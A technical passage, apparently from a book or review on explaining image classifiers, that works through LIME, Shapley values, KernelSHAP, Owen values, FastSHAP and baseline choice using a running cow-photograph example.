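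With the reference kernel, the eight masks of the cow picture and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.16 for the ears, 0.16 for the muzzle and 0.09 for the grass. If the photograph also contained 97 superpixels with no effect on the score, the coefficients for the ears and muzzle would roughly double to about 0.34 each, even though the cow and the classifier stayed the same. With 100 superpixels, revealing one more region in a half-hidden copy increases the copy's weight by only about 3%, so the kernel hardly matters and the coefficients are close to those for p = 0.5.

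### The limit of the coefficients

LIME draws its masks at random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for any bounded score, the unpenalised coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values depend on the classifier, the image, the segmentation, the fill and the kernel width.

The proof is little help in choosing the number of copies. The required number grows with d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels. For 60 superpixels and the default width ν, this factor alone exceeds 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when d is large or ν is small, and their experiments with 1,000 copies gave far better results than the bound would suggest.

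They also derived a formula for the limit. It combines weighted averages of the score over copies that show each region, and for a very wide kernel it reduces to

βⱼ = 2 × (average score when superpixel j is visible − average score over all copies)

For the ears this gives 2 × (0.85 − 0.675) = 0.35, as in the regression. The formula also equals the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. If RISE used the same regions, the same fill and p = 1/2, it would therefore rank the regions in the same order as wide-kernel LIME, although the scores would differ.

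Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the formula for two simple kinds of classifier whose behaviour they knew completely. One is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel and the fill is black, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over k superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(k−1) when the kernel is wide, so the coefficient falls from about 1/2 for two superpixels to about 1/32 for six. This happens because the detector needs every superpixel that contains part of the shape, even a sliver, and a random mask seldom shows all six at once. An object split across many superpixels can therefore look unimportant even though the classifier needs all of it.

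The other kind is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed number and adds up the products. The coefficient of a superpixel is then the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's fixed number times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. It does not depend on the kernel width. A superpixel that already matches its fill gets a coefficient of zero, however strongly the classifier responds to that part of the image. This matters for the default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, because superpixels are by design fairly uniform in colour and this fill may change them very little.

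Garreau and Mardaoui tested both results on MNIST handwritten digits, with five runs of 1,000 copies and the default penalty. The coefficients agreed closely with the predictions for the shape detector, and the researchers describe the match for the linear classifier as perfect.

They could not write the limit as simply for real networks, so they approximated each network by a linear function. They averaged the network's gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original, then applied the linear formula. The result for each superpixel equals the sum over its pixels of integrated gradients, a white-box attribution method. On 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, they compared the top five superpixels from LIME with the top five from this approximation. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in both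 lists, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On 1,000 larger photographs it fell to 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for random choices. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three superpixels out of five. LIME's behaviour is well understood for simple functions, but for a modern network the linear approximation finds only about half of the superpixels LIME ranks highest.

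### Choosing the superpixels

LIME can credit a region only as a whole, so the segmentation determines what an attribution can refer to. LIME also has no coefficient for a property of the entire picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a rule that no combination of visible and hidden superpixels can describe.

Large regions suit LIME well. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. It labeled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible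 cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from a second look, but a shift this large is unlikely to come from that alone.

Small cues are harder for LIME to find. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. Many of the pages carry an identification code that gives away the class, and earlier work had found that networks rely on it. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME with standard superpixels and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text. The text-box version ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15, LIME with SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, placed the code among its top five regions only 5 times.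 On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the code with the background. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector suggests another possible cause. If the code is spread over several superpixels and the network needs all of it, LIME gives each piece only a fraction of the credit. The comparison starts from pages on which the text boxes had succeeded, so it does not measure how often SLIC finds a code that the text boxes miss. Even so, an investigator who had used only SLIC would have missed the shortcut on most of these pages.

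The same experiments show how segmentation affects the regression. Agreement between runs is the average rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same page, where 1 means identical rankings. R² is the share of variation in the scores that the linear model reproduces.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 |
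| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The highest agreement comes from a plain grid of sixteen cells, which ignores the text, although Telnoff and colleagues credit regions that match the structure of the page. The number of regions seems to account for much of the difference, because a regression with fewer coefficients can estimate each one better from the same number of copies. SLIC also has higher agreement than quickshift but a lower R², so a steadier map does not necessarily mean a better fit.

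The text boxes also had the best insertion score, which rises when the top-ranked regions quickly restore the classifier's confidence. But when Telnoff and colleagues treated the page background as another region, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.18. How the background is handled evidently matters as much as the boxes do.

Segmentation can also add variation. Quickshift has settings for the trade-off between colour and position, the scale at which it estimates density, and the maximum distance over which it links pixels, as VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels* explains. If the user does not supply a seed for the segmentation algorithm, lime picks one at random. Fixing that seed and saving the segmentation makes the regions comparable between runs.

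### Samples, seeds and kernel width

Even with fixed regions, two runs give different coefficients because they use different masks. In the cow regression at p = 0.5, the linear model misses every score by exactly 0.175, up or down. The standard error of each coefficient is about 2 × 0.175 / √n for n copies, which is 0.011 for 1,000 copies and 0.035 for 100. A thousand copies are easily enough to distinguish the ears from the grass, but would not be enough to distinguish two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01. A photograph cut into 60 pieces may contain many such pairs.

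LIME's instability depends on the settings and on how it is measured. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the top 20 superpixels. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 superpixels. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports more consistent results. It compared ten runs on each of 100 images, with fixed superpixels, and scored how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten regions with the largest average coefficients. On a scale from 0 to 1, LIME scored 0.89, and two versions that fill the hidden regions with generated content scored 0.85 and 0.72. The ten strongest regions are the easiest to rank consistently, which explains at least some of the difference between the studies.

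Tan and colleagues blame the kernel for the instability they found. Their formula, with a width of 0.25, gives a copy of a 20-superpixel image with half the superpixels hidden a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The scores then contribute almost nothing to the objective, so the penalty dominates and the coefficients shrink towards zero. This diagnosis is right for the kernel they write down, but the cosine distance that lime uses by default gives the same copy a weight of 0.50. An investigator should therefore check which distance the code uses before accepting the kernel as the cause.

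A kernel width can only be interpreted together with the distance function it is used with. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the reference code, sets the width to 25 and draws 5,000 masked copies. With cosine distance, this gives every copy a weight above 0.999, so the weighting has almost no effect. Xplique uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45.

### Signs of a poor fit

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear model may not match the classifier even close to the original image, so they proposed estimating how well it fits on the masked copies and showing the user the result. The fitting routine in lime returns the R² of the fit and the linear model's prediction for the original image. For the cow at p = 0.5, R² is 0.68 and the linear model predicts 1.075 for the full photograph. The classifier's actual score is 0.9, and no probability can exceed 1. The prediction is too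 high because the linear model adds up the ears and the muzzle as if each contributed separately.

R² can fall even when the linear model's errors shrink. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.31, while the typical error falls from 0.175 to 0.063. The scores vary less when nearly everything is visible, so the remaining errors are a larger share of the variation. R² can also be high by chance when there are few copies. An unpenalised regression with 60 superpixels and 150 copies reaches an R² of about 0.4 on pure noise. Testing the linear model on masks not used in the fit avoids this.

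Low values are common. Telnoff and colleagues report averages from 0.22 to 0.57, and Tan and colleagues found values near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. A map drawn from a poor fit looks as definite as any other. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) handles this better by computing the weighted fit for each image and taking it into account when interpreting the maps.

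### Variants that aim at stability or fit

Tan and colleagues offer two main remedies within a framework called GLIME. The binomial version builds the weights into the sampling, drawing copies near the original more often and then counting all copies equally. As the number of copies grows, it converges to the same explanation as LIME with their kernel, and they report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies. Stability alone is weak evidence here, because under their formula with a width of 0.25, a copy hides a given region only about once in nine million draws. Almost all of a few hundred copies would therefore be the untouched photograph, and repeated runs would agree without revealing anything about the regions. However, their code derives from the official LIME implementation, which uses a different default distance, so the formula may not describe what they ran.

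The Gaussian version adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no baseline, and its copies stay close to the original in pixel values. But it estimates how the score responds to small disturbances, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing the cow's head. Ten participants compared explanations of wrong predictions and rated GLIME 3.42 out of 5 for helpfulness and LIME 2.33. The participants had no way to see what the network used, so their ratings measure how convincing the explanations were.

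Tan and colleagues also review earlier fixes for LIME. A deterministic variant replaces random sampling with clusters and nearest neighbours from the training data, but the result may be a poor local approximation. Another variant trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to supply better weights. Both need training data, which an outside investigator may not have. A third variant keeps LIME's sampling and uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough copies, which adds substantial computing time.

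A linear model cannot reproduce an interaction, no matter how many copies it is fitted to. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) therefore replaces the linear model with neural decision trees, which can represent non-linear behaviour. Even an ordinary decision tree could reproduce all eight scores of the cow picture by splitting first on the ears, then on the muzzle if the ears are hidden, and then on the grass. The investigator would get a set of rules instead of one number per region. The rules are harder to draw as a heat map, but they show explicitly that either part of the head is enough.

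KernelSHAP keeps the linear model. It drops the penalty and changes the weighting so that the coefficients become Shapley values.

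## Dividing the score among regions with Shapley values

The regions' Shapley values add up to the difference between the original image's score, v(N), and the baseline's score, v(∅). Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint profit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. For an image, the regions correspond to the employees and the class score v(S) to the profit. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values that explain a model's prediction.

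### Averaging over every order

Suppose that the investigator starts from the baseline image, reveals the regions one at a time and credits each with the change in the score when it appears. These credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all orders. The cow picture has six:

| Order | Ears | Muzzle | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, M, G | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E, G, M | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
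| M, E, G | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| M, G, E | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| G, E, M | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| G, M, E | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The averages sum to 0.8, which is the full score of 0.9 minus the baseline score of 0.1. Single deletions gave 0, 0 and 0.1, leaving 0.7 of that difference unassigned. A single deletion measures only what a region adds when it appears last, and a redundant region adds nothing at that point. Single insertions measure what each region adds when it appears first. They gave 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, which sum to 1.5 because they count the head twice.

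Many orders place the same set S before region i, so the average can also run over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Chen and colleagues also give the Shapley value as an integral. It is region i's expected effect on the score when every other region is visible with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. For the ears, the effect is 0.7(1 − p), which averages 0.35. In RISE and LIME, the choice of p could reverse the ranking of ears and grass. The Shapley value removes that choice by giving every p equal weight by convention, although nothing about the photograph makes every p equally relevant.

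In the cow picture, each region's Shapley value equals its effect at p = 1/2 because no more than two regions interact. Suppose the cow also had horns H, and any one of the ears, muzzle or horns was enough to add 0.7 to the score, making it 0.1 + 0.7 max(E, M, H) + 0.1 G. Ears, muzzle and horns would then have Shapley values of about 0.233 each, which sum to 0.7. At p = 1/2 each would get only 0.175, so a quarter of the head's 0.7 would not be assigned to any region.

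### What the axioms mean for an image

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, state for image classifiers:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅). A map for "cow" distributes exactly as much credit as revealing the whole picture adds to the score.
- Linearity: if one model's score is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. For two networks whose logits are averaged, the investigator can therefore average the two maps. This does not carry over to the probabilities, because softmax is not linear.
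- Symmetry: two regions get equal attributions if swapping one for the other never changes the score. Ears and muzzle are such a pair.
- Dummy: a region gets zero if it never changes the score, whatever else is visible. The ears change nothing in the full photograph, but they are not a dummy, because they add 0.7 when the muzzle is hidden.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a different set of properties, including one they call consistency. It requires that if a network changes so that the ears contribute at least as much as before to every set of regions, the ears' attribution does not fall. They conclude that any additive method that gives different values violates either consistency or local accuracy, which requires the explanation to reproduce the score of the original image. LIME violated local accuracy in the cow picture, where its linear model predicted 1.075 for a score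 of 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the symmetry and dummy axioms suit images badly. They say that because convolutional networks pool neighbouring pixels, a region could matter even if none of its pixels had an effect on its own, and the dummy axiom would then wrongly give the whole region nothing. This cannot happen, because if no pixel ever changed the score, revealing the region pixel by pixel would never change it either. A pixel that is redundant next to its neighbours still earns credit in the orders where it comes before them, as the ears do. They also object that two pixels in different places rarely have identical effects, but this only means that the symmetry axiom seldom applies, not that it is wrong.

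### KernelSHAP

*InstaSHAP* (2025) traces the result behind Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. In the KernelSHAP regression, a mask with s of d regions visible has the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the model to match the baseline image and the original exactly. The intercept must equal v(∅), and the coefficients must sum to v(N) − v(∅).

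For the cow picture, the six remaining masks each have weight 1/3, and the best fit under these constraints is 0.35 for the ears, 0.35 for the muzzle and 0.1 for the grass. These are the exact Shapley values, but the linear model predicts a score of 0.45 for the ears alone, where the true score is 0.8. Exact Shapley values therefore do not guarantee that the linear model approximates the classifier well.

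The regression recovers the Shapley values because it satisfies the four axioms. With any weights that depend only on mask size, the coefficients are linear in the scores and equal for interchangeable regions, and the constraint gives them the right sum. The dummy axiom also requires the particular weights that KernelSHAP uses. If the masks with one visible region had twice their proper weight, the ears and muzzle would get 0.39 each and the grass would get 0.02 instead of the 0.1 it adds to every set.

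### How many masks are enough

Running all 2⁵⁰ masks of 50 superpixels would take about 36,000 years at a thousand masked copies per second. KernelSHAP therefore samples masks with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that the resulting error comes almost entirely from random variation, not bias. For a modified version, they proved that the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, as it does in RISE. They also recommended drawing each mask together with its complement, which shows the regions the first mask hides. Orders can be paired in a similar way. In the cow picture, averaging the results from any order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values.

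Sampling orders directly is the main alternative. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) gives a simple bound on the sampling error for attributions to the channels at each position of an image. Applied to 50 superpixels and a probability score, this bound requires about 6,100 orders for a 95% chance that every attribution is within 0.05 of its true value. Each order takes one more pass than there are regions, as *GRAIL* (2026) notes for explanations of time-series models, so the total is roughly 300,000 passes for one image. This is a worst case, and far fewer passes are enough when most regions have small and steady effects.

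Measured errors are still substantial at common settings. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared sampled values with almost exact ones for text classifiers. With the sample setting at 1,000, KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically 10% to 43% of the largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. A method that samples each feature separately had errors of 16% to 84%. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for image networks that use 196 patches. A map made from a thousand masks may still show the main regions correctly, but small differences in its colours mean little.

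Better sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate Shapley values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes that grow as n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for a variant called LeverageSHAP, where n is the number of regions. The constants are unspecified, so these rates do not give the number of samples needed for a particular image. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on tree models for tabular data. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but with 280 features, methods that take more samples for features whose effects vary did best. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset also favoured these methods. The same may hold for photographs, which often contain many irrelevant superpixels, but the experiment did not include images.

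### Cutting the image into halves

The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software saves queries by grouping pixels into a tree of rectangles. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, describe how it works:

1. Query the original image and the baseline.
2. Cut the image in half along its longer side and query each half alone.
3. Credit each half with the average of two effects, one when it appears before the other half and one when it appears after.
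4. Cut the piece with the largest total attribution in half and repeat, showing or hiding every other piece only as a whole.
5. When the budget runs out, spread each remaining piece's credit evenly over its pixels.

Each cut requires two queries. The recurrence for the query count gives (2/3)(4ᵏ − 1) queries for a complete tree with k levels of cuts, so dividing an image into 64 regions takes 2,730 queries. Computing the unrestricted Shapley values of 64 regions involves 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks.

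The result is an Owen value, which generally differs from the Shapley value because it leaves out every set that contains only part of another group. For the cow with horns, if the tree puts the ears and muzzle in one branch and the horns in the other, the horns get 0.35 and the ears and muzzle get 0.175 each. All three have the same effect on the classifier and would have equal Shapley values. The horns get twice as much only because the first cut separated them from the other two. Zhou and colleagues defend this kind of result by requiring symmetry only within a group, which makes the choice of groups part of the explanation.

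Selecting the piece with the largest total also carries a risk. If half a rectangle supports "cow" and the other half counts against it, the total may be close to zero and the algorithm may never cut that rectangle.

Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with a tree of regions built from the picture itself. They start from single pixels and repeatedly merge neighbours, preferring regions that are small, compact and uniform in colour. They tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries. On 574 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, their maps matched the objects' outlines better than maps from rectangles, but the rectangles did slightly better on the insertion score. Twenty graduate students ranked four kinds of map for four pictures and put the new method first in 51% of cases, against 6% for the rectangles.

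A test with an artificial classifier is more informative than outlines or preferences, which don't show whether the numbers are closer to the Shapley values. The classifier returned the visible fraction of the object, so the right answer was known. The new tree did better than the rectangles at every budget. But this classifier is additive, with no interactions, and its evidence follows the object's outline exactly, which is the situation the new tree was built for. An object that blends into its background would be harder.

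### Networks trained to output Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, move most of the cost to a training phase. They train a second network, the explainer, to output all attributions for an image in a single forward pass. The training needs no true Shapley values. It draws random images and random masks, with masks distributed as in KernelSHAP, and penalises

(v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of the predicted attributions of the regions in S)²

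An explainer that minimised this loss perfectly would output the exact Shapley values for every image. Jethani and colleagues report that their explainer runs orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each image.

Covert, Kim and Lee extend the idea to vision transformers, networks that usually cut an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. Their method, ViT Shapley, hides patches by blocking attention to them instead of turning them grey. The original network may still behave oddly when most patches are missing, so they fine-tune a copy on random partial images until its predictions stay close to those the original makes for the full image. They then use this copy, called a surrogate, to compute v(S).

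The explainer's average error, measured as the Euclidean distance over all patches, is provably at most the square root of 2H(L − L*), where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact values, and H is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Training that brings L closer to L* therefore pushes the average error toward zero. The bound cannot certify an individual map, because L* is unknown for a real network and the bound averages over images. Checking that the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅) does not help to detect errors either, because the method adjusts every output to have that sum.

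Someone with only black-box access cannot block attention or fine-tune the network's weights. Training an explainer also makes sense only when there are many images to explain, because estimating Shapley values for a single image by sampling takes less computation.

Later work keeps the basic design. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains a similar explainer for weighted Shapley values and compares it with FastSHAP using a score for including top-ranked features, since true values are impractical to compute for high-dimensional data. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) adapts the approach to neural operators, networks that map one function to another. *GRAIL* instead trains one of its explainers directly on Owen values. Its FastSHAP-style version learned only to output the average attribution until it received each input's position.

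### A unique answer to a question the investigator chooses

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem assumes a fixed way of turning masks into images. As Chen and colleagues write, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". The investigator turns the classifier into one by choosing a baseline, and the axioms do not constrain that choice.

Suppose the investigator fills the hidden regions of the cow picture with a green that the network cannot distinguish from grass. The baseline score rises to 0.2, and hiding the grass no longer changes the score. The Shapley value of the grass falls from 0.1 to 0, while the ears and muzzle keep 0.35 each. Both sets of values satisfy all four axioms, so the grass has no single Shapley value until the baseline is fixed. Sarpong and Commey regard the definition of v as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

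A related objection is that Shapley values average over some images that are almost entirely grey. In a random order, a region is equally likely to appear at any position, so with 50 superpixels, one comparison in ten starts with fewer than five regions visible. KernelSHAP more heavily samples masks that show very few or nearly all of the regions, and about 27% of its masks show five regions or fewer. LIME's masks nearly always show about half the regions. Few classifiers have been trained on photographs that are 90% grey, so part of a Shapley value may describe how the network reacts to grey images and not how it recognises cows.

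Defenders of Shapley values reply that many other explanation methods must also choose how to remove image regions. Chen and colleagues make this point and note that different choices serve different purposes, such as tracing which information a prediction depends on or describing the function that the model computes. They advise against a single fixed baseline and recommend averaging over many replacement values drawn from data. To address unnatural inputs, Covert, Kim and Lee propose training with random masks, so that partial images resemble the network's training data.

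The reply shows that Shapley values are not uniquely arbitrary, since occlusion with a green baseline would also give the grass 0. But making this reply means accepting that the axioms alone cannot justify a map, and people often use them to do so. The reply is also weaker on nearly blank images, because the Shapley formula requires them and occlusion never produces any. Fine-tuning a surrogate addresses that problem, but it explains a different network from the one that made the decision.

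### Interactions behind a single number

Even with a fixed baseline, very different classifiers can have the same Shapley values. For all three classifiers below, the values are 0.35 for the ears, 0.35 for the muzzle and 0.1 for the grass. The scores shown are for images with the grass hidden.

| Rule for the head | Neither | Ears alone | Muzzle alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
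| Either part is enough | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Each part adds separately | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both parts are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |

The last column is the score with both parts, minus the score with each part alone, plus the score with neither. It is negative when the parts duplicate each other and positive when neither works without the other. The first and last rules give identical heat maps, but if mud covered the cow's ears, the score would not change under the first rule and would fall by 0.7 under the last.

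The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over sets of the other regions, much as the Shapley value averages single effects. In the original cow picture, the index is −0.7 for the ears and muzzle and 0 for both pairs that include the grass. The score of 0.8 is then the sum of separate effects of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 and a shared term of −0.7. The ordinary Shapley value assigns half of the shared term to the ears and half to the muzzle, so each gets 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, as before.

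*InstaSHAP* lists several competing ways to extend Shapley values to interactions, published between 1999 and 2023. Some methods use interactions only to help estimate Shapley values. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) fits a model in which at most k features interact at once and derives the Shapley values from it. With k = 2, this model can represent the cow picture exactly.

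Fifty superpixels have 1,225 pairs and 196 patches have 19,110, too many for a heat map to display. Interactions also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose the logit for "cow" is −2 with the head hidden, showing the ears or the muzzle adds 3 each, and the only other class has a logit of 0. The two parts do not interact on the logit scale. The probabilities, however, are 0.12 with neither part, 0.73 with one and 0.98 with both. This gives an interaction of −0.36, which makes the parts look redundant only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

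Four queries are enough for a first test of whether two particular regions duplicate each other, without computing the full index. The rest of the photograph stays visible in all four, which avoids nearly blank images. For the ears and muzzle, the score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.9 with only one of them visible and 0.2 with neither, which again gives an interaction of 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7.

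## Choosing what replaces a hidden region

No pixel value means "absent" to an image classifier. The network processes a black patch like any other dark object. Grey, blur and noise are also image content, and the network may associate any of them with some class. The change in score after a region is hidden therefore combines the effect of removing the original content with the effect of adding the replacement.

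The instruction "fill with zeros" is ambiguous because many pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images before an image reaches the network. A zero inserted before that step is black, while a zero inserted after it is the average colour, which for ImageNet is a mid grey. Two investigators who both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different colours.

Covering part of an image with black can raise the score of a class even when the covered part shows that class. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used an overhead image that a network classified as agricultural land with a score of 0.90. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 0.99. With most of the image blacked out, it was still 0.38. An occlusion map with this fill would mark the covered farmland as evidence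 against farmland. Klotz and colleagues note that a patch may be too small to lower the score when a class covers most of a scene, which explains why the score did not fall but not why it rose. The network may have responded to the rectangle itself, or the rectangle may have covered something that counted against the class.

They add that zero is an even stranger choice for satellite images with extra spectral bands, because some near-infrared radiation is always present and a zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning.

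### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way regions are hidden rather than by the information lost.

The cow picture shows how such a shift affects a map. Suppose the investigator also marks a patch of sky, which has no bearing on "cow", and each hidden region lowers the score by an extra 0.02 because grey patches are unusual inputs for the network. The Shapley values become 0.37 for the ears, 0.37 for the muzzle, 0.12 for the grass and 0.02 for the sky. The sky's value comes entirely from its grey replacement. This bias doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for every region, but a real bias may depend on a patch's size, shape and contrast.

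Jain and colleagues measured the bias by blacking out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and classifying the results with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a random half of each image hidden, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

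The same bias affects explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions from two colours agreed only slightly better than random rankings would. Changing the baseline colour would therefore have produced a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

Vision transformers can work without a fill. ViT Shapley, for example, blocks attention to hidden patches. In a small transformer called ViT-S, Jain and colleagues instead dropped the hidden patches' tokens, the lists of numbers that represent each patch and its position. The model's predictions stayed spread across the classes and often did not change even when large parts of the image were missing. When the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

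This comparison changes both the network and the method of hiding, so it doesn't show that transformers are immune. A later example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) suggests they are not. A transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Dropping tokens can remove only whole patches and, like blocking attention, requires more than black-box access. Switching off activations inside the network also avoids pixel fills but needs the same kind of access.

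Another option is to retrain the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches randomly removed, it tolerated much more masking before its predictions changed. ViT-S, with the tokens for masked patches dropped, behaved almost the same with or without such training. After retraining, however, the explanation describes the retrained network instead of the original, as with the surrogate in ViT Shapley.

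### Constant colours, blur and noise

Filling a hidden region with a constant colour takes little compute, is exactly reproducible, and reveals nothing about the hidden pixels except the region's outline. By default, the lime package fills each superpixel with its own mean colour, which still reveals the average colour of the hidden pixels.

Trying more fill colours does not always help. *Inpainting Insights* tested eight constant fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. None of the eight LIME maps ranked the band-aid first, although the network's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. According to the paper, such failures may occur because the fill is too close to the original colour or because the outline of the hidden region reveals what was there.

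Blur, which Fong and Vedaldi chose for its lack of sharp edges, also keeps the colours plausible, but it removes too little. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) blurred 2,000 correctly classified photographs in full, with the same 10-pixel blur radius as in their version of the learned masks. The original class still scored 0.32 on average, and about 0.9 for some photographs. With a fully blurred baseline, Shapley values distribute only the difference between the original score and the blurred image's score, so evidence that survives blurring, such as colour and coarse shape, gets no credit.

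Noise destroys more of the original content, but each draw gives a different image, so the investigator should average over several draws. Noise also has a grain unlike anything in ordinary photographs.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared these fills. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a segmentation network to outline each bird, and replaced everything inside the outline. They then used the Inception-v3 classifier to predict the species.

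| Content inside the bird's outline | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with new content that matches the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that it removes more of a bird's distinguishing features than blur or grey does. Judged by the drop in the network's accuracy, noise removes even more, but low accuracy doesn't show that a replacement is neutral. Noise may push the network towards another class, and a correct guess after inpainting may come from the habitat, which is genuine evidence that should remain. The bird's silhouette also stays visible under blur, grey and noise, so part of the network's accuracy on those images may come from the bird's shape.

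### Sampling the replacement from data

Instead of looking for one neutral fill, an investigator can average the classifier's output over many possible contents of the hidden region. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this approach for images from a 2008 method called prediction difference analysis. The score without region w is

p(class | image without w) = Σ p(content | rest of the image) · p(class | image with that content in w)

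where the sum runs over the possible contents. In practice, the method approximates the sum by sampling:

1. Move a window of 10 × 10 pixels across the image, one position at a time.
2. At each position, draw ten replacement contents, run the ten copies through the classifier and average the class probability.
3. Compare the original probability with this average on a scale of log odds, where odds are p / (1 − p).
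4. Give each pixel the mean result of all the windows that covered it.

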